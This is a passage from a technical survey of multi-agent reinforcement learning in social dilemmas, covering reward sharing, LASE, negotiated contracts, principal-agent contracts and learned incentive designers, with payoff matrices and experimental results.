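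The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, reward exchange gives the row player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3s |
| **Defect** | −3(1 − s) | −2 |

At $s = 2/3$, a defector facing a cooperator gets (2/3)(0) + (1/3)(−3) = −1, the same as it would get by cooperating. Against a defector, both moves give −2. The level is therefore 2/3, and cooperation is strictly better if the players keep less. At $s = 0.6$, it is better by 0.2 against either opponent. In this game, guilt in inequity aversion removes only the greed, but sharing also removes the fear because an exploited cooperator passes part of its loss to the defector.

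In this matrix, cooperating costs a player $d = 1$ and gives the other $c = 2$. If a larger group splits the benefit $c$ equally among the other players, the level becomes

$$s^* = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)}$$

With the same cost and benefit, each player can keep 1/3 of its reward in a group of five and 2/11 in a group of ten. These shares stay the same if every reward is multiplied by ten or shifted by a constant, whereas MATE's token would have to grow tenfold if the rewards did.

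### Choosing whom to share with

Equal sharing can send reward to players whose actions don't affect the giver. Suppose ten players form a ring, and each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. With equal sharing, they can again keep only 2/11 of their reward. If each player instead shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 2/3, however large the ring.

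Willis and colleagues define a general self-interest level for such unequal transfers. They look for the pattern of transfers that makes cooperation every player's best choice and maximizes the smallest share any player keeps. A linear program can find this pattern, but it needs $n2^{n-1}$ constraints for $n$ players. A 17-player game took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

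Targeting doesn't help when everyone affects everyone else equally, or when one central player interacts with nine others who don't interact with each other. The central player has to motivate all nine out of its own reward, so it can still keep only 2/11 of it.

Equal sharing also works poorly when a group needs a division of labour. In one three-player example, welfare is highest when exactly two players cooperate. The players are identical, so equal sharing gives them identical incentives and cannot determine which one should defect. Unequal transfers can settle this, but the players must agree on the defector beforehand, and each can then keep only 3/11 of its own reward.

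### Estimating the level in Harvest and Cleanup

Nobody can list every policy in a Markov game and check which is best, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training agents with smaller and smaller shares. The agents played the Melting Pot versions of Harvest and Cleanup, with seven agents in each game.

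Training started with one agent and added the others gradually, with each learning only from its own reward. In Harvest, groups of up to four preserved the orchard, but larger groups stripped it. This is expected, because an agent gets the full benefit of an apple it picks but bears a smaller share of the later loss as the group grows.

Willis and colleagues then introduced reward exchange and lowered the share in stages of 9,000 episodes. Starting from selfish policies made the test harder, because the agents had to unlearn their old behaviour. The table gives the mean collective return over five runs for shares near the estimated level.

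| Share each agent keeps | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues took the largest share whose mean was not statistically worse than the best one. This put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. The difference between the games depends on the significance threshold. They used a threshold of 0.1 and rejected a share of 0.29 in Cleanup with a p-value of 0.06. At the more common threshold of 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate.

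These shares look small partly because there are seven agents. An agent that keeps 0.25 of its own reward receives 0.125 of each other agent's, so it values an apple it picks twice as much as one picked by another agent. The ratio is also two to one in the standard matrix game when each player keeps 2/3. By this measure, Cleanup is about as hard as the matrix game. Guo and colleagues have since included reward exchange in SocialJax, where another agent's reward can count for a quarter, a half or three quarters as much as an agent's own.

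Sharing also changed how the agents divided the work. In a recorded Cleanup run before sharing was introduced, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After sharing was introduced, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If each agent kept 0.25 of its own reward and the six harvesters picked equal numbers of the 4,613 apples, each harvester would receive a reward of about 673 and the cleaner about 577.

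Willis and colleagues tested their estimates on agents that had learned the game alone. When these agents kept the estimated share of their rewards, they cooperated and did better than agents trained on the common reward, perhaps because their own actions had a clearer effect on what they received. They also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when they kept slightly more. The estimate may therefore be too strict for groups that have not already learned to defect.

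Willis and colleagues found that defecting in Harvest always earned more reward, whereas the Schelling diagram in SocialJax showed fear but not greed. The maps and sampled policies differ, so each result may be accurate for its own version of the game. In the Melting Pot version, though, an incentive would have to stay in place after the group had learned to cooperate.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating either kind makes more of it grow, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that started in a full group never learned this and ate almost only red mushrooms, while agents that started alone and were gradually joined by others learned to eat green ones. Reward exchange slightly lowered the group's return. Selfish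 learners can therefore do poorly even when their incentives don't conflict.

### Learning the shares during play

Agents can also adjust their shares while they learn the game. In *D3C* (2020), each agent keeps its current mixture of its own and others' losses as long as its loss is falling, and changes the mixture otherwise. This rule comes from an attempt to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total loss. Willis and colleagues object that D3C also tries to keep transfers small, so it may not reach the best outcome. Even when the price of anarchy is 1, its ideal value, there can be several good equilibria, and the agents may fail to settle on the same one.

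LASE, which *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* introduced in 2024, instead sets a separate share for each partner at every step. Agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i^{\text{tot}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w^{ji} r_j$$

where $w^{ji}$ is the share of agent $j$'s reward that goes to agent $i$, and $w^{ii}$ is what agent $i$ keeps. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the transfers are zero-sum.

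The share depends on how much better the partner's action was for the giver than the giver expected:

$$w^{ij} = \frac{Q^i(o^i, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \hat\pi^j(a')\, Q^i(o^i, (\mathbf{a}^{-j}, a'))}{(N-1)\left(\max_{a'} Q^i - \min_{a'} Q^i\right)}$$

Here $Q^i$ is agent $i$'s estimate of its own future extrinsic reward after everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}$. The sum is a counterfactual estimate that replaces partner $j$'s action with each alternative $a'$, leaves the other agents' actions unchanged, and weights the results by the predicted probabilities $\hat\pi^j$. The denominator is the range of $Q^i$ across the partner's possible actions. If the result is negative, the share is zero.

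To predict a partner's action, a LASE agent uses its own observation to guess what the partner sees, then feeds that guess to a network trained on the agent's own play. Unlike LIO, it doesn't need to know the partner's reward, parameters or learning rule, but it must see the partner's actions.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula simplifies to giving away $1 - p$ of agent 1's reward when agent 2 cooperates, where $p$ is the probability with which agent 1 expected agent 2 to cooperate. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gives it nothing. A partner that cooperates unexpectedly therefore gets a large share, but one that always cooperates soon gets almost none, so the incentive weakens as cooperation becomes more common.

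It also matters whether the rewards are positive. In the standard matrix, a defector facing a cooperator earns 0 and has nothing to share, while two cooperators can share only their losses. In the simplified equations for LASE, the gradient for two players who are equally likely to cooperate remains −1, the same as without sharing. Raising every reward by 3 leaves the dilemma unchanged, but the same equations then lead to cooperation with probability 2/3. A fixed share just below 2/3 would make cooperation the better choice in both versions.

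### What LASE achieved

LASE was tested on a Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.2 for being exploited. Both agents learned to cooperate about 93 per cent of the time. The simplified equations for LASE would give a cooperation rate of 83 per cent.

LASE was also tested in Coin, a four-agent Cleanup, a sequential Stag Hunt and a snowdrift game, with five runs each. In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gave every agent a reward of 6 and the agent that cleared it a penalty of 4. LASE had a higher collective return than LIO, inequity aversion and ordinary actor-critic agents in all four games, and it came close to the maximum in the Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game. Agents that directly maximised the group's reward did better than LASE in every game except the Stag Hunt, where they waited too long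 to hunt.

With eight agents in Cleanup, LASE's total was 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity aversion and 1.3 for LIO. In an eight-agent snowdrift game, LIO scored 20, while agents with no incentives scored 135. This suggests that LIO was poorly tuned for these games. LASE's designers note that someone has to set the scale of the rewards agents give away by hand.

Replacing the predicted policy with a uniform guess had a limited effect on collective return. It mainly affected the size of the gifts, which were 35 per cent smaller with the prediction than with the guess in Coin and 24 per cent smaller in Cleanup.

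In one Cleanup run, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but received the largest gifts. LASE's equality score of 0.80 seems to include gifts, because four agents cannot score above 0.75 when one of them has nothing. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward scored 0.50. Ordinary actor-critic agents scored 0.82, but only because they all earned almost nothing.

Most of the evidence still comes from LASE's designers. Two of them later worked on a method based on fines, described in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests the method on Coin, the Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game, and compares it with D3C but not with LASE. D3C learned to leave the other player's coins alone, but more slowly than the new method.

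### Why a selfish agent would agree

Adding 3 to every reward in the standard matrix makes it easier to see what each player gives up. Mutual cooperation then earns each player 2, and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player gives away a third of its reward, both still defect, because the other player would lose 1 by cooperating and get back only a third of the 2 it added to the giver's reward. The giver ends up with 2/3 and the other player with 4/3.

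A lone giver can profit by committing to give the other player slightly more than half of its reward. The other player then cooperates, the giver defects and earns 3, and each has about 1.5 after the transfer. Both do better if they agree to give away just over a third of their rewards, with the agreement taking effect only once both have signed. Each then earns 2, compared with 1 if either refuses.

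Keeping the agreement is harder, because an agent that stopped sharing its reward while its partner continued would raise its own from 2 to about 2.67. Willis and colleagues therefore assume that the agents can make binding commitments and value a common currency equally. They argue that a single commitment before the game is easier to specify than a payment for every action in every state.

Even then, signing isn't rational for every agent. In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, mutual cooperation earns 3, and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. A player who expects the other to back down has no reason to sign and give up the payoff of 4. In a larger group, an agent may also prefer to stay out of an agreement among the others. Requiring everyone to sign removes that option, but lets any one agent block the agreement.

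Players may also disagree about what is fair. Willis and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's rewards are three times as large, so that mutual cooperation earns 9 and 3. The high earner is tempted to defect if it keeps more than half of its reward. If each player gives half to the other, both end up with 6. The high earner still does better than the 3 it gets from mutual defection, but it might demand more. To address this, a neutral party could hold whatever is not needed as an incentive and pay it only to players who cooperated. The final rewards could then be 8 and 4.

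LASE needs no agreement, and its designers argue that it protects the giver by withholding gifts from partners that exploit it. When they put one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted agents, it gave the most to the one that always cleaned and the least to the one that only picked apples. With three ordinary learners, its gifts led one of them to clean, so the LASE agent could pick apples too. When an agent trained to maximise the group's reward replaced the LASE agent, the group earned a similar total, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

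An owner could therefore benefit from using LASE among agents that don't share. The reason to keep sharing among other LASE agents is less clear. The formula bases gifts only on how a partner's action affects the giver's extrinsic reward, so an agent that cleans receives gifts whether or not it gives any. LASE therefore doesn't solve the second-order dilemma, because an agent that picks apples can keep its whole reward and leave the others to reward the cleaner.

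The LASE paper leaves open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts. When rewards are negative, as in the standard matrix, a "gift" is a share of a loss, and a selfish recipient would have reason to refuse it.

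## Binding contracts between agents

A contract, unlike a gift, takes effect only if the agents agree to it. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation to the start of a Markov game. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and the others accept or refuse it. If all accept, the environment enforces the rule for the rest of the game; otherwise, the agents play the original game without transfers.

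Under a contract, agent $i$ receives at each step

$$r_i' = r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \tau_i(s, \mathbf{a}), \qquad \sum_i \tau_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = 0$$

where $\tau_i$ is the transfer to agent $i$ in state $s$ after everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}$. The transfers are zero-sum. Unlike a fixed share of reward, they can depend on what each agent has just done, so a contract can attach a payment to one particular kind of behaviour.

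### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma agree that a player who defects alone will pay the other an amount $t$. The row player's rewards are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 + t |
| **Defect** | −t | −2 |

With a payment of $t$, cooperating is better than defecting by $t - 1$ whatever the other player does, so any payment above 1 removes the dilemma. Christoffersen and colleagues use a payment of 1.5, which makes cooperating better by 0.5. If only one player defects, both end up with −1.5.

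A selfish player has a reason to sign because it expects a payoff of −1 under the contract and −2 without it. Neither player pays anything when both cooperate, so the payment can be larger than 2, the most that one player's cooperation is worth to the other. A very large payment may still cause problems during training, when exploring agents defect by accident.

### Why every equilibrium is optimal

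Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises social welfare if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everyone can observe the full state and all actions. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour at any point in the game, including points that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent's threat to refuse a contract that would make it better off.

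The proof relies on a contract that makes the best joint policy the only sensible one to follow. Whoever departs from that policy pays a penalty larger than anything it could gain. The contract also moves reward from the other agents to the proposer until each of them gets only what it would have earned without a contract. The proposer, agent 1, then receives

$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq 1} V^j$$

where $W^*$ is the highest possible social welfare and $V^j$ is what agent $j$ earns if the negotiation fails. Agent 1 cannot change the second term, so it does best by proposing a contract that achieves $W^*$.

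In the standard matrix, $W^*$ is −2 and agent 2 earns −2 without a contract, so agent 1 can get 0 by proposing that both cooperate and that agent 2 pay it 1 per round. An equilibrium can't have a total of only −2.4. Agent 2 would get at least −2, because it can always refuse a contract, so agent 1 would get at most −0.4. Agent 1 could do better by offering a contract under which both cooperate and agent 2 gets −1.9. Agent 2 would accept, and agent 1 would get −0.1.

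Full observation matters because every departure from the agreed policy has to be penalized. If the agents can see everything, there is always a best joint policy without randomness, so any other action is a visible breach. In Cleanup with limited views, an agent could stop cleaning without anyone noticing.

With three or more agents, the timing of their answers to a proposed contract also matters. If they all answer at once, a good contract can fail, because an agent that expects another to refuse gains nothing by accepting. This problem disappears if they answer one after another. The last agent then knows that its choice decides whether the contract takes effect, and the earlier agents can count on it to accept.

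In the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to agents that see only part of the state. They show that richer sets of contracts still lead to higher welfare, though not necessarily to the maximum. The difficulty then shifts from incentives to search, because a larger set contains better contracts but takes longer to explore.

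Huang (2026) is more pessimistic about such rules, arguing in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that no realistic mechanism can remove all of the welfare loss, but that agents can close the gap if they give weight to one another's welfare. This is consistent with the theorem if realistic mechanisms don't meet one of its assumptions, such as full observation. But it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to how much welfare a practical contract can recover.

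### Why learning agents refuse good contracts

The theorem assumes that agents know what a contract will lead to, but learning agents have to find this out by signing it, and at first they play badly under it.

Suppose agent 1 proposes that a lone defector pay 1.5 and that agent 2 also pay a fee of 0.9 in every round. The fee doesn't depend on agent 2's move, so cooperating is still better than defecting by 0.5. Once both have learned to cooperate, agent 2 earns −1.9, slightly more than the −2 it gets without a contract. But agents that have only ever defected will keep defecting for a while after they sign, and agent 2 then earns −2.9, so it learns to refuse the contract. Without practice under the contract, neither agent discovers that it was worth signing.

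Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, MOCA imposes randomly drawn contracts on the agents. Each agent's policy takes the contract's terms as an input, so the agent learns to play under the whole range of terms. In the second phase, the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept, since they can now see what each one leads to. The method draws on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to handle many different weightings of several goals.

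This makes signing voluntary only after training. In the first phase, agents have to play under contracts they would have refused, so one party must control the training of all of them. Agents with separate owners would need to share a simulator or trust someone else's account of how agents behave under a contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in one-move games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a public goods game, and in three longer games. In Harvest, an agent paid the others when it picked an apple with few other apples nearby. In Cleanup, the others paid an agent for the waste it cleared. In a traffic game, cars approached a merge with an ambulance behind them, and drivers that went ahead of the ambulance had to compensate it. The comparisons included selfish agents without contracts, agents with a gift action, agents that learned to negotiate and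 play at the same time, and a centrally trained group. Contracts learned with MOCA produced higher welfare than selfish training.

These contracts also contain a good deal of human knowledge. The agents negotiated only the size of the payment, because the researchers had already decided which behaviour would trigger it. Their rule for Harvest in effect defines overharvesting. LIO's incentive functions have to learn such distinctions, and sometimes forget them. A single number is also easy to explore at random, but a contract with dozens of terms would be much harder.

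A party outside the game could instead search for the contract's terms. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the contracts tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. The method treats feasibility and performance as separate goals and picks contracts that should be most informative about the trade-off between them. In social dilemma environments, it found feasible contracts that significantly improved coordination and overall system reward.

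### Promises that nobody has to accept

Agents that promise one another payments before a game, without negotiating, do not always reach an efficient outcome. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) show this for a setting where all players make binding offers of payments that depend on the moves everyone then chooses. The offers can be of any size, and recipients cannot refuse them. Inefficiency can arise even though the players have complete information and contracting costs nothing.

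A small change to the standard matrix shows how this can happen. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 0 to 0.5 and the other rewards stay the same, mutual cooperation still has the highest combined reward, −2. Suppose each player promises to pay 2 to the other if it defects alone. If both keep these promises, cooperating is better for each of them, and both earn −1.

But agent 1 can do better with a different promise. It withdraws its own penalty and offers agent 2 a payment of 1.1 whenever agent 2 cooperates and agent 1 defects. Agent 2 now prefers to cooperate whatever agent 1 does, since against a defector it gets −3 + 1.1 = −1.9 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Agent 1 defects and gets 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 instead of −1, but the two agents' combined payoff falls to −2.5.

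Agent 2 cannot prevent this by making other promises, because agent 1 can cancel any of them by promising to pay the same amount back. Each player can therefore secure nearly −0.5 for itself. Mutual cooperation is stable only if both players get at least that much, but it gives them only −2 to divide, so no efficient equilibrium exists.

In the original matrix, the same trick would earn agent 1 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, which is worse than cooperating. In general, buying the other player's cooperation while defecting oneself costs a little over $P - S$, and it pays if

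$$T - (P - S) > R$$

This is true when greed, $T - R$, is larger than fear, $P - S$. In the standard matrix both are 1, so mutual promises are just enough to sustain cooperation.

The negotiated contract avoids the problem because its proposer can demand payment as well as offer it. In the altered game, agent 1 could again propose to defect and pay agent 2 for cooperating, which would earn agent 1 −0.6. But it does better by proposing that both cooperate and that agent 2 pay it 0.9, which earns it −0.1. Agent 2 gets −1.9 either way. An agent that makes a one-sided promise can only give reward away, so it can't collect a share of the gain from an efficient outcome.

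The guarantee of optimal welfare also depends on only one agent proposing contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two agents can make proposals and the guarantee fails. Taking turns may help, though. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that a certain type of efficiency is more common in equilibrium when two players make binding offers in turn instead of simultaneously.

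### Who keeps the gain

In the equilibrium of the contract game, the proposer keeps the whole gain from cooperation. In the standard matrix, agent 1, the proposer, gets 0, while agent 2 gets −2, the same as without a contract. If the agents can choose only how much a lone defector pays, each gains 1. A narrower set of contracts can therefore be fairer, though less powerful in general.

Economists study such lopsided bargains with the principal-agent model. A principal offers payments that depend on an outcome, and an agent decides whether to accept and then how to act. A valid contract usually must meet three conditions. The action the principal wants must be the agent's best choice (incentive compatibility), the agent must expect to be no worse off by signing (individual rationality), and the agent must never have to pay the principal (limited liability). Limited liability rules out the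 fee of 1 that agent 2 pays in the proof.

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, ask what happens when the principal must offer one contract to agents of different ability. The principal collects everything the agents earn and returns a share $\alpha$ to each, where $\alpha$ can change at every step. If agent $i$ accepts, the two sides receive

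$$\text{agent } i: \ \alpha\,\theta^i r^i - c \qquad\qquad \text{principal}: \ (1-\alpha)\sum_j \theta^j r^j$$

Here $r^i$ is the agent's reward from the game, $\theta^i$ is its hidden ability, and $c$ is the cost of taking any action. The sum runs over the agents that accept. If no agent changes its behaviour, $\alpha$ changes how the total is divided but not its size.

A principal that maximizes only its own return pushes $\alpha$ down to the point where agents barely break even. Tłuczek and colleagues point out that this also removes the agents' reason to explore and improve. They make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents, because a principal that learns too fast may offer nothing before the agents have learned to refuse.

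They then add a penalty to the principal's objective, equal to $\lambda$ times the variance in accumulated reward among all parties, including the principal. Suppose two agents have each just earned 3, with no costs and no earlier earnings. An $\alpha$ of 2/3 would leave each of the three parties with 2. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the principal maximizes its objective for that step by offering only 1/2, which gives it 3 and each agent 1.5. The principal cannot aim only to minimize variance, because the parties are also perfectly equal when no agent signs and nobody earns anything.

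The first test used a modified version of Coin with two agents. An agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, before scaling by ability. The table shows means over five runs, and the last column shows what the worst-off party received.

| Principal | Welfare | Equality | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agents only) | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |
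| Selfish | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Also values total reward, λ = 12 | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The selfish principal left everyone much worse off, including itself. The variance penalty produced the most equal division, and the worst-off party did better than with the fixed share. But none of the contracts raised welfare much above the 44.6 that the agents earned without a principal. This version of Coin doesn't penalize the owner of a stolen coin, so cooperation probably can't add much welfare. The results show that a contract can divide reward fairly among unequal agents, but they are weak evidence that it makes them cooperate.

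In a second game, the agents gathered resources, traded them and built houses. With a small variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$, welfare averaged 306, compared with 171 without a principal and 181 with the fixed share. Equality was 0.913, about the same as with the fixed share. With $\lambda = 1$, welfare fell to 152. The five runs behind the average of 306 differed widely late in training, so the result needs replication.

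### Learning the smallest payment

A principal has to know how much to pay agents, but they might not reveal this. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for a principal and an agent that are both learning. Only the agent acts, but its actions affect the rewards of both.

First, the principal estimates the smallest transfer that would make the agent take action $a$ in state $s$:

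$$\tau^*_s(a) = \max_{a'} Q(s, a') - Q(s, a)$$

$Q$ is the agent's expected future reward after an action, without any transfers. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the transfer for cooperating is 1, the gap in the matrix between the payoffs for defecting and cooperating. The principal finds the transfer by binary search. It offers a fixed amount over a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent takes the action, and raises or lowers the offer.

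In the second stage, the principal runs an ordinary learning algorithm that treats the agent's actions as its own and subtracts the estimated transfers from its reward. This makes a selfish principal maximise social welfare. Let $V(s)$ be the highest value of $Q$ in state $s$. The principal's reward in each step then becomes, on average,

$$r_p - \left(V(s) - Q(s,a)\right) = r_p + r_a + V(s') - V(s)$$

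where $r_p$ and $r_a$ are the two rewards and $s'$ is the next state. Over a whole episode, the $V$ terms cancel except for the first. The principal is left with total welfare minus $V(s_0)$, which is what the agent could have earned on its own. As in the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues, the payer's interest coincides with the group's because the payer keeps the whole surplus.

Helou proves that the welfare lost through learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The proof requires the agent to visit every state often enough and to learn well. However, Helou's second condition compares the agent with the policy that would be best without transfers. An agent that ignored every offer would meet this condition, but the principal could not steer it. The comparison has to include the transfers for the argument to work. Even then,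 the agent must respond honestly to each offer, because an agent that could hold out would refuse 1.1 in the hope of being offered 1.9.

In the simulation, an agent moves along a line towards a goal and can go fast, go slowly or take a detour that reduces pollution. Pollution harms only the principal. Without transfers, the agent mostly went fast. A subsidy for the detour, fixed at the same amount in every state, raised welfare and lowered pollution. This supports the general case for payments, but the experiment did not include the binary search or the second stage.

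### When the agent is wrong about the world

The right to refuse a contract protects an agent only if the agent can predict the contract's consequences. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study an agent with mistaken beliefs about how its actions change the state. The principal knows the true probabilities and looks for the payments that cost it least under them while still making the desired action look best to the agent.

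Suppose cleaning a river costs the agent 0.5. Cleaning brings back the fish with a probability of 50 per cent, and both sides know this. It also brings back a rare bird with a probability of 10 per cent, but the agent believes the probability is 25 per cent. Neither returns if the agent does nothing. A contract that pays when the fish return has to pay 1, which gives the agent 0.5 on average and covers its cost. A contract that pays when the bird returns has to pay 2. The agent again expects 0.5 but receives only 0.2 on average, so it loses 0.3 on average by signing.

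Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged results over 20 trials in small random environments with five states, three actions and three steps. When the principal and agent held different beliefs, the principal promised more, paid less and ended up better off than when they shared beliefs. The agent received less than it expected. Every contract still satisfied individual rationality, because that condition uses the agent's own beliefs.

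To exploit the error, the principal has to know what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues gave the principal about 300 candidate models of the agent's beliefs and let it update how likely each one was over 200 episodes. It could learn only from the agent's choices, since the state changes according to the true probabilities. The principal identified the agent's model when episodes had three steps, but sometimes failed when they had one, because several models predicted the same choices. When the list didn't include the agent's model, the principal's estimates did not settle on a single candidate. Even small errors in the estimate could noticeably change the payments and the principal's return.

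The agent in these experiments never updates its beliefs over the 200 episodes it plays, even though its payments repeatedly fall short of what it expects. An agent that compared the two would probably correct the error or stop signing contracts, and the principal's advantage would then be temporary.

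## A central designer that learns the incentives

A principal offers contracts to serve its own interest, and agents can refuse them. An incentive designer usually tries to raise social welfare, and it imposes rewards and fines whether or not the agents agree. This removes the second-order dilemma, because no agent has to give up reward to make the others cooperate. But the designer has to learn which incentives work, and someone has to fund them.

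Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) point out in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* that adding everyone else's reward to each agent's own would always align the agents. But an agent can be slow to learn from this common reward because much of it doesn't depend on what that agent does, so designers look for smaller, better-targeted incentives.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann and colleagues add a planner to a two-player game. It sees both players' moves and adds a bonus or a fine to each player's reward. Its incentives don't enter social welfare $V$ directly, so they can raise it only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore predicts each player's next update and chooses incentives that would make welfare higher after it. For small updates, the gradient with respect to the planner's parameters $\phi$ is

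$$\nabla_\phi V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \sum_i \kappa \left(\nabla_\phi \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i^{p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta_i} V$$

where $V_i^p$ is player $i$'s expected incentive reward and $\kappa$ is the players' step size. The factor in brackets measures how a change in the incentives would change player $i$'s update, and the last factor measures how that update would affect welfare.

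In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that switches to cooperation loses 1 and gives the other 2, so welfare rises by 1. Raising the bonus for cooperating by 1 raises the player's probability of cooperating by $\kappa$ at the next update, so each player contributes $\kappa$ to the gradient. For a giver in LIO, the figure was $2\kappa$, because the giver ignores the recipient's loss.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in three games where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1. The players started with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes. In one test, they then played another 4,000 with the planner switched off. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end, averaged over ten runs.

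| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation lasted after the switch-off only in the Stag Hunt. There, a player that defects against a cooperator earns 2 instead of 3, so neither player has a reason to defect once both are cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same move earns 4, and the players went back to defecting.

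In Chicken, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3.5, so mutual cooperation is again unstable. But a player facing a defector does better by cooperating, which earns 2 instead of 1. In equilibrium, either one player defects and the other cooperates, or each cooperates with probability 2/3, so that both cooperate 44 per cent of the time. Mutual cooperation averaged 53.8 per cent in the experiment, which is higher than in any equilibrium, so some runs were probably still changing when the experiment ended.

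The planner did much worse when it had to estimate the effects of its incentives from play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average incentive per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31, while cooperation fell to 61.3 per cent. A designer outside a simulation would be closer to this case, because it would rarely know the players' exact expected rewards.

### Bonuses, fines and who pays for them

In the standard matrix, a bonus for cooperating has to exceed 1, and so does a fine for defecting. If the designer offers a bonus of 1.1, it pays 2.2 in every round once both players cooperate. This is more than the gain in social welfare from cooperation, which is only 2 (from −4 to −2). The designer also has to keep paying, because the players would return to defection without the bonus.

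A fine of 1.1 changes the players' incentives by the same amount, but neither player incurs it once both cooperate. The designer must still deduct 1.1 from any player that defects while exploring, or that player will learn that defecting earns more reward than cooperating.

More generally, if a player cooperates with probability $\theta$, a bonus of $b$ for cooperating adds $b\theta$ to its reward on average, and a fine of $b$ for defecting subtracts $b(1-\theta)$. The planner's objective includes a small penalty for both, so it favours bonuses when defection is more common and fines when cooperation is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once the players mostly cooperated, it fined defection instead, and the incentives it handed out fell towards zero.

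A designer that can charge fees can turn a bonus into a fine. If it charges each player 1.1 per round and returns 1.1 to those who cooperate, a cooperator breaks even and a defector loses 1.1. Both players still gain from the scheme, since each earns −1 instead of −2. The choice between a bonus and a fine therefore partly determines whether the designer or the players bear the cost.

The planner can also be limited to moving reward from one player to the other. This worked almost as well as unrestricted incentives in Chicken and slightly less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the average was 69.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 45.3, about what seven successes and three complete failures would produce. The failures seem to come from learning rather than the restriction, because if a forager had to give a lone hunter slightly more than 1, hunting would be the better choice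 whatever the other player did. Baumann and colleagues instead suggest that redistribution cannot make mutual hunting more attractive and mutual foraging less so, as this game requires.

Whether a bonus counts as a loss depends on how welfare is defined. Helou includes the principal's reward in the total, so transfers cancel out. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) instead subtracts an institution's spending from the population's payoff, and allows the efficiency of incentives to vary. It proves that the best incentive is either zero or close to a simple target. Incentives chosen to maximise cooperation, or to achieve it at the lowest cost, generally differ from this target.

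### Learning from the next episode

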